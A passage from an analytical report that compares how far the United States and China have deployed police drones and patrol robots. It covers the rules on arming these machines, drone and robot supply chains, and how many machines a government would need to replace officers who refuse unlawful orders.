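The same change could matter even more in China. Citizens there cannot vote the leadership out, so their labour is one of the few things the party needs from them. Strikes over unpaid wages have force partly because somebody has to do the work. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated industry could ignore more of them. This would extend the pattern Xu found, in which surveillance let local governments provide fewer public goods.

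American oligarchs would first have to weaken the courts, newspapers and rival parties that can still expose them, while Xi would be strengthening controls that already exist. Hadshar notes that regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because of stronger or more successful rivals abroad. China's leaders still face such a rival in the United States, and poor decisions by a state that values loyalty over competence would hurt it in that competition.

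## Police drones and patrol robots in use today

A leader who doubted that the police would obey an unlawful order might want machines to carry it out instead. Police in the United States and China already use drones and robots every day, but nearly all of these machines only film people or remind them of rules, and officers still make the arrests. Apart from fines that start with a traffic camera, neither country seems to have automated enforcement yet.

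### What police machines do to people

The table sorts police machines by what they do to people, starting with the mildest.

| What the machine does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Remote camera: a person steers it and watches | Robot dogs, older drones | Hand-flown drones |
| Self-navigation: it finds its own way and a person decides what to do | Drones that fly to emergency calls | Drones launched from city docks, some patrol robots |
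| Automatic warning or fining | Speed and red-light cameras, usually with human review | Traffic robots (warnings only), traffic cameras |
| Physical restraint | Trials | Makers' claims |
| Weapons | One improvised case, in Dallas in 2016 | No known police use |

The Dallas robot did more harm than the traffic robot in Hangzhou but was less independent. Officers steered it by remote control and set off its explosive themselves, while the Hangzhou robot picks out riders to warn without an officer's help. To replace officers, a leader would need machines that could use force without a willing operator, and no police force seems to have any.

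### Drones that arrive before the officers

In an American "drone as first responder" programme, a drone takes off when an emergency call comes in and sends live video to the officers on their way. Chula Vista, California, started the first programme in 2018. Early programmes often needed a pilot and an observer on a roof to watch for other aircraft. At the end of 2024, police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received permission to fly without an observer, according to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*. Newer drones launch themselves from rooftop docks, and one operator can oversee several at once, according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*.

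Nobody knows how many agencies run drone-as-first-responder programmes. An undated estimate from CJTTEC, a consortium that studies police technology for the Justice Department, puts the number of agencies that use drones at about 1,700, of which only several dozen send them ahead of officers. But by February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire departments, held the federal waivers needed for such a programme, according to an article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Lipton, 2026, *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*). An agency with a waiver may not have bought a drone yet, so the number of working programmes is probably well below 1,000.

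Police departments report good results from drones. According to the police trade site Police1, Oceanside, California, decided to add two drones after a trial halved response times for its most urgent calls (*Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system*, 2026). Orlando's police flew more than 900 missions in about eight months of testing (Police1, *'Keep our community safe': Fla. city launches DFR unit*, 2026). Another Police1 article, *2025*, claims that in a quarter of responses a drone let ground units return to service before they reached the scene. These figures come from people who favour the programmes, but a drone can plausibly show that nobody needs to go. Drones save officers' time on false alarms and minor calls but help much less when someone has to be detained.

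Drones also collect information that police can use later. An analysis of Chula Vista's programme found that police often sent drones to calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music, according to TechSpot. Flock Safety, whose number-plate cameras many departments already use, added plate readers to its drones in 2025. A president with a list of opponents would find such drones more useful for locating people than for arresting them. Federal agencies also have their own aircraft, and the border agency flew large unarmed Predator drones over Los Angeles during the protests of June 2025.

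### Flying beyond the operator's sight

American drone pilots normally have to keep their aircraft in view. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this rule, and in April 2025 it simplified the process for police and fire departments. In the roughly seven years before that, it issued 976 waivers for first-responder drones. In the eight months after, it issued more than 950 to public safety agencies, about ten times the earlier rate, according to the FAA's *Drone Debrief*. The fast-track waivers can also cover flights over people and moving vehicles. Police1's *FAA expands drone oversight and operational access for public safety agencies* reports that in 2026 the FAA opened these waivers to volunteer emergency services.

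A general rule for long-distance flights, known as Part 108, has taken longer. In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to finish it by 1 February 2026, but the agency missed the deadline. DroneXL attributes the delay to a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft should give way when they meet at low altitude. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December, four days before a new deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The delay has probably not held the police back much, because they can get waivers.

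Federal control of the airspace gives a president an advantage over cities. The FAA could withdraw a local police department's permission to fly drones while federal drones stayed in the air. It already restricts flights for security reasons, and in October 2025, during immigration raids in Chicago, it banned most drone flights around the city for nearly two weeks. A president attempting a self-coup would have much stronger reasons to do the same over Washington, where a ban would also stop journalists from filming troops with drones.

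### Robot dogs and security robots in American cities

Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot is the best-known ground robot in American policing. By late 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada used it. Spot keeps its own balance and climbs stairs, but an officer decides where it goes. In March 2024, the Massachusetts State Police sent one into a house in Barnstable to look for an armed man, who shot it. Sending the robot spared an officer that risk, but officers still had to end the standoff.

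Wheeled patrol robots have been less successful. New York's police tried a camera robot from the company Knightscope in the Times Square subway station in September 2023. An officer had to accompany it, and it could not use the stairs. The police stopped using it after a few months. The city returned a leased Spot in 2021 after a public outcry but bought two in 2023. Opposition in American cities has mostly delayed the use of such machines rather than prevented it.

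### Traffic robots and city drones in China

Chinese cities mostly use their robots at road junctions. Hangzhou put one on duty in December 2025 and has stationed 15 around West Lake since the May 2026 holiday, according to the Hangzhou government's *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026). The robots detect riders who aren't wearing a helmet or who stop over the line, and tell them to correct the violation. If a rider ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to a police centre, according to the Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). In Shenzhen's Longgang district, a humanoid directs traffic and warns riders with no officer present, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). The police there plan to use robots in drink-driving checks and to collect evidence. Shanghai has two humanoids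 that serve as auxiliary police near an exhibition centre, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026).

These are real deployments, but much of the information about them is publicity. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson promoted the Hangzhou robots online as a routine part of city life. In August, Yang, Li and Baptista of Reuters described one Hangzhou model, the T2, as part of a pilot to hand repetitive traffic duties to robots. It runs on wheels and has "no gun, no power to arrest". The robots' hand signals follow the traffic lights, so the junctions would presumably work almost as well without the robots. Ordinary roadside cameras, which supply evidence for fines, already play a larger part in punishing drivers.

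China has patrol robots with more physical power, but they are not common. Shenzhen's airport introduced a wheeled robot called AnBot in 2016, and its makers advertised an electric-shock device that a person could trigger remotely. In late 2024, police in Wenzhou patrolled with a ball-shaped robot that, according to its maker, can fire nets and tear gas. There is no publicly known case of police using either robot's weapons on a suspect. Videos from early 2025 show a small humanoid robot walking beside officers in Shenzhen, but they seem to be advertising rather than footage of a real patrol.

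Chinese police fly drones to watch traffic, search for missing people and monitor crowds. The government publishes no national count of police drones and little about how much they do without a pilot. Several city governments have each put their drones on a shared platform, so police and other departments can use the same docks. This saves money, but it also lets whoever controls the platform direct drones that would otherwise belong to several departments.

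### The humanoid robots ordered in Guangxi

In November 2025 UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, won a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) to supply robots, mainly its Walker S2 humanoids, in Fangchenggang, a city in Guangxi on the border with Vietnam. The buyer was a robotics testing centre, although many reports presented the deal as an order for robot border guards. According to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*, the money was for the centre and an AI education project. An AFP report in Business Recorder, *Humanoid robots to trial guiding crowds at Chinese border crossings* (2025), describes border management as one of several uses the project would test, along with logistics and factory patrols. UBTech did not say whether the robots would run on AI or be operated remotely by people. A month earlier the company had won another Guangxi contract, worth 126 million yuan,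 also for a data-collection and testing centre, according to TechNode (2025).

Some robots may have reached the crossings since then. In July 2026 the Polish technology site CHIP claimed that the first ones were guiding travellers, answering questions and scanning containers, while human officers reviewed the data, but it didn't say how many robots were in use (*Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?* (2026)). A similar Turkish report, Sözcü's *40 milyon doları ülke sınırına yatırdılar*, gives a different height for the same robot, and no Chinese authority seems to have confirmed either account. Even if both are right, the robots give directions and check cargo documents, and nothing suggests that they can refuse someone entry or stop a person who runs.

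### Rules on arming police machines

On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, officers attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot close to him and detonated the explosive. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. Texas had no special rule for this use of robots, so the ordinary law on deadly force applied. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

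North Dakota had passed a law on armed police drones a year earlier. The original bill banned all weapons on them, but after a police lobby group objected, the legislature banned only lethal ones. Police there are therefore allowed to fit drones with Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets.

A California law, AB 481, requires police to get approval from their elected local government for military-style equipment. In 2022, San Francisco's police proposed a policy that would let robots kill when lives were in imminent danger and other options were inadequate. The Board of Supervisors approved it by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November, but after protests the board reversed itself a week later and banned lethal use for the time being. Because AB 481 had made the police publish the plan, the supervisors could change their minds before any robot had killed anyone there. Dallas had no such debate before its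 police used a robot to kill.

Since 2018, federal law has forbidden anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the FAA's authorisation. The law does not cover ground robots, and it leaves the decision to an executive branch agency. The main federal changes of 2025 and 2026 are faster waivers for drone flights, the unfinished Part 108 rule on such flights, and a December 2025 law that lets trained state and local officers bring down threatening drones. None of them limits when a police machine may use force on a person.

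Some plans in the United States would arm drones with weapons that are not meant to kill. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed drones that could stun school attackers, but it paused the project after most of its ethics board resigned. In 2025 Florida funded a school trial of drones that remote pilots can fly at a gunman and that can fire pepper gel. Stopping a school shooting is probably the easiest use of such drones to support, but police could later ask to use them on crowds.

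China's published rules leave similar gaps. Its 1996 regulation on police weapons sets out when officers may use batons, tear gas and guns, and was written for weapons held by a human officer. National drone regulations in force since January 2024 deal mostly with registration, pilots and airspace. China limits automatic fines more clearly. Since 2021 its Administrative Penalty Law has required agencies to review recordings from automatic equipment before using them as evidence for a penalty. A robot that fined people with no human check would break this law, though an agency could make the check very brief.

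In 2022, Boston Dynamics, China's Unitree and four other robot companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The pledge does not prevent a buyer from adding a weapon, as the Dallas police did with a bomb-disposal robot.

### Work that still takes people

To arrest someone who struggles, officers have to hold the person without seriously injuring them, handcuff and search them, and take them away. UBTech's Walker S2 robot can lift 15 kilograms with each arm, according to CHIP, but an adult weighs far more. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that the company said in January 2026 that the robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker, and factory work is much more predictable than a fight.

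Machines may take over part of crowd control sooner. A wheeled robot can guide travellers to the right queue, but a hostile crowd could walk around it or tip it over. Drones are harder to stop. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers. People still flew the drones and loaded the gas, but far fewer had to stand near the crowd.

Patrol robots and drones also need people to maintain them. The Hangzhou government's *AI traffic robot 'Hangxing-1' debuts on streets of Hangzhou, China* (2025) reports that patrol robots in Yunnan run for six to eight hours on a charge, so a robot would need three or four charges to cover a full day. The Walker S2 can change its own batteries, but technicians must still repair damaged machines and collect drones that come down in the wrong place. Like the engineers who run a surveillance system, these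 technicians could refuse to work.

Judgement is the hardest task to compare. Spotting a missing helmet is easy, but deciding whether a shouting man is dangerous, ill or just angry takes more understanding. Police who answer to courts and voters need machines that get this right. A leader who wanted to clear a square by force might accept many mistakes, so poor judgement would hinder abuse less than it would hinder ordinary policing.

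### Could they replace officers who refuse?

To replace most officers who refused an order, machines would have to restrain people and keep working for days in bad weather while a crowd attacked them. The government would also need enough machines in one place, and control over them. In the United States, where separate agencies own the police drones, a president would need a federal fleet or remote command of local drones. China's shared city platforms would make central control easier, though Beijing would still have to connect the cities' systems to one another.

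Remotely operated machines could help a leader before autonomous ones can. Suppose that breaking up a protest takes 200 officers, but only 100 of the city's 1,000 are willing, so the order fails. If 20 operators could do the same job with tear-gas drones from anywhere in the country, the leader could choose the 20 most willing people from the whole national force. These numbers are invented, and gas may not disperse a determined crowd. But with remote operation, the leader would no longer need to find willing officers where the protest is, even if a person still controlled every drone.

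Drones flown from one national centre would change more in the United States than in China, because Chinese leaders can already bring in troops from other provinces, as they did in 1989. An American president can also move federal officers between cities, but there are few of them and local residents often notice their arrival. A federal order for many tear-gas drones, to be flown from such a centre, would therefore be a better warning of a seizure of power than robots at road junctions, and a serious one even if every drone still had a human pilot.

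## Drone parts and drone factories in the United States and China

A government that wanted thousands of police drones would need factories to build them and a supply of motors, batteries and electronics. Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones and about nine-tenths of the magnets used in drone motors. The Pentagon has ordered about 30,000 small attack drones and plans to buy 60,000 more, but American manufacturers still depend heavily on Chinese materials. That dependence would hurt the United States most in a war with China, because armies lose drones in huge numbers. It would limit a president using police drones at home much less, because those drones usually survive their flights and can be reused.

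### Inside a small drone

Four electric motors turn the propellers of a typical small drone. A circuit board called the flight controller calculates how fast each motor should spin, and speed controllers adjust the current to match. The frame also carries a battery, a camera and a radio.

China's position is strongest in motors. Each small motor contains roughly 5 to 15 grams of neodymium magnet, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, and Chinese factories make about 90% of these magnets. Rare earths mined in other countries often still go to China for the last stages of production.

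The quantities are small, however. A drone's four motors need 20 to 60 grams of magnets, so 200,000 drones would need 4 to 12 tonnes. The world makes well over 100,000 tonnes a year, mostly for cars, wind turbines and electronics. A government that planned ahead could keep enough magnets for several years of police drones in one warehouse, and CSIS recommends modest reserves of this kind.

The last column of the table comes from War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026), which counted American companies that meet, or claim to meet, the government's sourcing rules.

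| Part | Where supply is concentrated | American makers |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | China makes about 90% of the magnets | 16 |
| Batteries | China refines about two-thirds of the world's lithium and over 70% of its graphite for batteries | About 10 |
| Flight controllers | Chips from Europe, Taiwan and China; the cheapest boards are Chinese | 17 |
| Cameras | Cheap sensors from China; advanced infrared detectors from a few Western plants | 16 |
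| Radios | The cheapest video chips are Chinese | 17 |
| Airframes | Carbon fibre from Japan, the United States and China | About 36 |

A long list of companies does not mean large output, and some of these firms may buy their materials from China.

Chips are especially hard to trace. In *Drones*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) points out that many flight controllers that comply with American law use a processor from the European company STMicroelectronics, which has expanded its chip production in China to keep costs down. In a 2024 American survey of 200 companies, 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

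The United States is stronger in the small computers that let a drone recognise objects and steer itself. American companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design most of the chips in these computers. But Russian forces have used a cheap Chinese computer, the Orange Pi, to fly some of their drones autonomously. Restrictions on American chips would therefore probably not stop China from building police drones that navigate on their own.

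### DJI and the price gap

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, is the world's largest maker of small drones. It had 90% of the American commercial market and 80% of the world consumer market, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. The Hoover Institution puts its share of the world commercial market for small drones at 76%. China's share of the value of all drone exports in 2024 was only 47%, according to the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank. That figure excludes DJI's sales in China, and larger, more expensive aircraft from other countries probably lower it.

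Drones with American or European parts often cost several times as much as Chinese ones, according to CEPA, another think tank. In Ukraine, the small attack drones that pilots fly through video goggles rely heavily on Chinese parts and can cost several hundred dollars. In its 2026 budget request, the US Army priced a pack of six such drones at $34,846, or about $5,800 each. This overstates the difference, because the pack includes a ground controller and goggles. Tollast found that a flight controller and speed controller that met American rules cost about $180 together, while a comparable Chinese set cost $70. One expert told him that orders for drones could require non-Chinese magnets, but "at ten times the cost".

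Skydio's X10 is probably the closest American equivalent of the DJI models that police fly. A fair price comparison is difficult because Skydio often sells drones together with software and support. The price gap matters less to a police department than to an army. Even a $20,000 drone would cost less than a few months of an officer's pay and benefits, and it could fly for years.

### Skydio's batteries

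In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. Skydio assembled its drones in California but bought batteries from a factory in Dongguan, China, which had to stop supplying it. Skydio started rationing batteries and did not expect a new supplier until spring 2025, according to DroneXL (2025).

Many American police departments fly Skydio drones. The sanctions made new batteries scarce but did not ground the drones these departments already had. A longer cut-off would have hurt more, because batteries wear out. If a police drone made ten flights a day, rotating three batteries that each lasted 300 charges, the set would wear out in 90 days. A president who expected a cut-off could buy spares in advance, though batteries also age in storage.

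### The magnet controls after November 2026

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, during its trade war with the United States. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when a motor runs hot. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for about a week that May. The licences don't cover neodymium, so a drone maker can avoid them if its motors work with neodymium magnets that contain no dysprosium or terbium.

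In October 2025, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but China extended it by two months the day before, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

| Chinese control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
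| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, on foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths, and on some battery technology (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |

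The dates come from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on exports of critical minerals* (2026). Thermal cameras on drones use germanium. The military ban would probably not cover a company that sold only to police, but Skydio and many of its competitors sell to both.

### What Washington has done

In June 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to favour American drones and help the industry export them. An executive order cannot provide new money, so most of the effect has come from import restrictions and Pentagon contracts.

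The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise almost any device that emits radio signals before a company can sell it. On 22 December 2025 it added foreign-made drones and their main parts to its Covered List of security risks, which generally keeps new models off the American market. Drones on the Pentagon's approved list and those that meet federal "Buy American" standards are exempt until 1 January 2028, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. Companies can also keep importing if the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security approves their plans to move production to the United States.

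Companies can still import drone models that the FCC authorised before December 2025. In July 2026 the agency proposed to end these imports for "military-grade" drones, a category that would include any drone with a thermal camera. It had not made a final decision by early November, but it had begun to block new devices containing chips from companies on its Covered List, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

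Trump added tariffs in September. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) sets a duty of 100% on docking stations, drones over 25 kilograms and drones with thermal cameras, and 25% on most smaller drones. The 100% duty may affect police more than hobbyists, because drones that fly to emergency calls often use docks and thermal cameras. A further 25% duty on some parts starts on 9 February 2027 and will raise costs for American factories that still import those parts, unless they qualify for an exemption.

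### Orders and deliveries

The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme buys small attack drones in rounds. Military operators test competing models, and the Pentagon orders the best performers. The drones did better in the second round, even though it was harder. All 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, while only 24% of those in the first round had reached 10, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

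| | Attack drones | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First round, early 2026 | About 30,000 | Ordered; deliveries had begun by June |
| Second round, September 2026 | About 60,000 | Planned purchase |
| Whole programme | More than 200,000 | Target for 2027 |
| Sent to US forces in the Middle East | More than 1,300 | Delivered by 4 November 2026 |

The first and second rounds together come to 45% of the target. In June the Pentagon announced that the first 30,000 drones were "being delivered now" (*War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026)), but it does not seem to have published how many have arrived. In November it announced 25,000 "drone and counter-drone systems" for the Middle East, but more than 24,000 of them were counter-drone equipment, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The 1,300 attack drones may have come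 from other contracts.

Private factories are growing from a small base. In July 2025 the three leading American makers of small drones could together build about 48,000 a year, according to Tollast. Anduril has since built a large weapons factory in Ohio. MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, plans a second magnet factory that would raise its capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year from 2028. The Pentagon is an investor and guaranteed buyer. That capacity would be hundreds of times what the Drone Dominance target requires, though carmakers and other weapons manufacturers would want most of the magnets.

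### Will American output catch up?

Trump told reporters in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months, or by about September 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this overly optimistic and predicts that China will stay dominant until at least 2030. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the drone competitions, gave a more persuasive reason for optimism. He complained that a Wall Street Journal analysis of drone parts had left out dozens of American companies that had started making them.

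He is right that the number of companies is growing, and buyers now have reason to pay more for their parts. It is less clear where those companies get their materials. Ukraine expanded drone assembly faster than any other Western-backed country, yet nearly 89% of its drone-related imports by value came from China in the first half of 2024, according to FDD (2025). Most models on the Pentagon's list of trusted drones also contained Chinese parts, according to SOAA's *Pentagon’s “Trusted” Drone List Isn’t So American*, because the rules covered parts that handle data but not motors or batteries. The government has recently closed the gap for motors.

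Batteries will probably take longest. From 1 January 2028 the Pentagon may not buy Chinese battery materials, and manufacturers say that approving a new component takes 18 to 24 months, according to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026). A company that had not started by mid-2026 is therefore likely to miss the deadline. CEPA cites analysts who think the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for one common type of battery. Companies that want tariff relief for new factories must commit to construction before 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends.

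American factories could plausibly assemble several hundred thousand small drones a year by 2028. They will probably still need some Chinese battery materials, and their drones will probably still cost more than Chinese ones. This would be a serious weakness in a war with China but would matter much less for domestic policing. Giving five drones to each of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies would take 90,000 drones, about as many as in the Pentagon's first two rounds.

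### From military drones to police drones

Most of the drones the Pentagon is buying are one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves and so would be useless to police without changes. But a factory that makes them could use many of the same motors and electronics in a reusable drone. The models for close-quarters fighting are closest to what police need, because they might also be able to search buildings. The next Pentagon competition is for "bomber" drones, which drop weapons and return, and a manufacturer could probably adapt one to drop tear gas. The Pentagon already gives surplus equipment to police under a programme from the 1990s, so police could get drones without a new law.

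American police still fly many Chinese drones, though there is no official count. The FCC restrictions don't ground them. Even the FCC's July proposals would not make it illegal to fly equipment that people already own, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). States can go further, as Florida did in 2023 when it barred its police and other public agencies from using Chinese drones.

A Chinese supplier could stop making drones for American police, and it might also be able to use software to disable some of those it had already delivered. In 2017 DJI announced that its small Spark drones would not take off unless owners installed a battery update by 1 September. That update was a safety measure, and police can avoid unwanted updates by keeping a drone offline. A president who planned to use drones against opponents would still have good reason to choose machines that no foreign company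 could update.

Chinese leaders do not have this problem with DJI, because their own police can reach its factories and engineers. They could also draw on civilian drones, including agricultural drones that carry heavy loads and spray liquids. Tollast cites an estimate that Chinese farmers and contractors had 251,000 of these in 2024. Chinese law lets governments requisition private equipment in an emergency, but officials would have to collect each drone from its owner, and a police fleet would need trained pilots and new software.

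American import policy may also shift power from cities to the president. As old DJI drones wear out, local police will have to replace them with models that the executive branch allows on the market. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, is one of the two departments that decide which foreign-made drones get an exemption. Manufacturers that need its approval might hesitate to refuse if the department asked for remote access to the drones they sell to cities. There is no public evidence that it has asked, and cities could rule out remote access in their contracts.

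## Which country could equip an automated police force first

China could probably equip an automated police force first. Drones can follow a suspect, but such a force would also need machines on the ground that can guard a door or hold someone down. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Neither country could equip such a force today, because no company seems to sell a robot that can safely arrest someone who resists. Few published works compare the two countries on this question, so the estimates and judgements below are inferred from figures on output, prices and parts.

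### Who makes the robots

The number of industrial robots a country installs indicates how many robot suppliers and technicians it has, although most of these robots are arms fixed to a factory floor and cannot patrol a street. China installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world total, and Chinese companies made 195,000 of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which reports data from the International Federation of Robotics. The United States installed almost 38,500, according to Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026). China therefore installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, but only about twice as many per person.

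China is much further ahead in humanoid robots. The 2025 figures for individual makers come from the consultancy Omdia, as reported by CGTN (2026), and the 2026 figures from Counterpoint Research (2026).

| Maker | Country | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | More than 5,100 | 9,700 |
| Unitree | China | 4,200 | More than 7,000 |
| Galbot | China | No figure | More than 1,100 |
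| UBTech | China | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Leju | China | 150 to 500 | 650 |
| Figure, Agility and Tesla | United States | 150 to 500 each | Below the top five |
| World | | More than 13,000 | More than 22,000 |

Every estimate puts China far ahead in humanoid robot shipments, though nobody has an exact count. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 robots worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide and attributed only 78% of them to China, possibly because it counted where the robots went rather than who made them (Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026)).

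These totals overstate how many robots could do police work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research or producing training data. Many are also small. Unitree's popular G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, so an adult could push it over.

Four-legged robots are harder to compare because makers publish fewer figures. Boston Dynamics had about 2,000 Spot robots in operation in late 2025. Unitree dominates at least the research market. According to KrASIA, a trade association looked at 31 research papers led by American universities that used humanoid or four-legged robots, and 28 used Unitree's.

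One reason is that Chinese robots are cheaper. A four-legged Unitree costs about $4,600, while a comparable Boston Dynamics model can cost nearly $278,000, according to NDTV Profit's *How Trump's Ban On Cheap Chinese Humanoids May Stunt US Robotics*. The $278,000 figure is probably misleading, because it matches the value of a package that Los Angeles police received as a donation in 2023, which included Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot. The company first sold the basic Spot for about $75,000. That is still about 16 times the Unitree price, though Spot is also larger and sturdier than Unitree's cheapest models.

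### Joints, batteries and trade restrictions

A humanoid robot moves its limbs with joints called actuators, which combine a motor with gears that trade speed for force. According to KrASIA, actuators usually account for 40% to 60% of the hardware cost, and China also supplies most of the batteries, motor controllers and laser sensors. Morgan Stanley estimated that a full set of actuators cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere (UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026)).

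China has had its own weaknesses, including dependence on foreign high-end actuators and AI processors, as Cheung (2025) told a congressional commission in February 2025. Japanese companies have long led in precision reducers, and the Jamestown Foundation found that China still relied on outside suppliers for some components or for the machine tools that make them. China has probably become less dependent on foreign actuators since then. On 30 November 2026 Beijing announced that exporters of some complete robot joints would need a licence from 29 December, and governments seldom restrict exports of goods their countries struggle to make. The rules also cover some finished robots and the software that controls legged robots.

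The United States acted first, on 28 July, when the Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots from the American market (FCC (2026)). Companies can still sell models that the agency had already authorised, and the Pentagon can exempt others. New robots assembled in the United States will need more than 65% domestic content by value in 2028 and more than 75% in 2029, which will be difficult while most robot joints come from China.

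In October Trump also declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. The declaration allows him to impose tariffs, but he has not yet done so, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). An analyst at Morningstar told Fortune (2026) that losing the American market would not "materially slow" China's development of humanoid robots, because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets.

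The FCC's ban does not apply to federal government purchases, so ICE could buy Chinese robots that a private company could not import, unless another law or its own rules prevented it. Chen (2026) reports in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* that the House passed a bill in July to bar the armed forces from using them. That bill would not by itself stop a civilian agency such as ICE.

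### How many machines a police force would need

As an illustration, a typical American city of one million people would have about 2,400 full-time officers, since state and local agencies employ about 2.4 per 1,000 people. If each officer works 1,825 hours a year after leave and training, it takes 4.8 officers to keep one post filled for all 8,760 hours of the year, so the city can fill about 500 posts. If charging and repairs keep each robot out of service half the time, the city would need two robots per post, or about 1,000 in total, to fill the same posts.

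If the number of robots is scaled up by population, the United States would need about 340,000 and China about 1.4 million. China would need about 830,000 if the robots only had to match its two million regular officers, assuming each post takes 4.8 officers or two robots to staff.

Counterpoint expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026. If Chinese companies keep their 97% share, they will ship about 48,500 and everyone else about 1,500. The table counts all 1,500 as American, which favors the United States. It also assumes that police get every robot made after 2026, except in the last row, and that no robot wears out.

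| Scenario | Years for the United States (340,000) | Years for China (1.4 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at the 2026 level | About 227 | About 29 |
| Output grows 50% a year | About 11 | About 6 |
| Output doubles every year | About 7 | About 4 |
| Output doubles, but robots are available only a quarter of the time | About 8 | About 5 |
| Output doubles, and police get a tenth of it | About 10 | About 7 |

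The growth rate of robot output matters far more than the share of time each robot is available for work. If robots broke down twice as often, each country would need twice as many, but if output doubled every year, that would delay either country by only about a year. Under the same assumption, China's much larger output would put it only about three years ahead, because it needs four times as many robots.

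Output might not grow that fast. IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030 would require output to nearly double every year from Counterpoint's 2026 figure, and China's economic planning agency has warned of a bubble in the industry. American output could also be higher than in the table. Musk has talked about making a million Optimus robots a year, and a factory that made even a tenth of that would reach the American total in under four years. But Tesla shipped at most about 500 humanoids in 2025.

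Price would probably not stop either government. If actuators account for half of the hardware cost, a full-size humanoid costs about $44,000 with Chinese actuators and about $80,000 with actuators from elsewhere. The American fleet would then cost about $27 billion and the Chinese one about $62 billion, before software, repairs and profit. ICE and the border agency already have uncommitted funds worth several times the cost of the American fleet. A city might be less willing to spend $80 million on 1,000 robots of its own.

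A seizure of power might need robots only in the capital. At the same ratio, Washington, with about 700,000 residents, would need 700 robots, and Beijing, with about 22 million, would need 22,000. By the estimate above, each country makes that many in just under half a year, so something other than production prevents an automated force in either capital today.

### What could hold it up besides output

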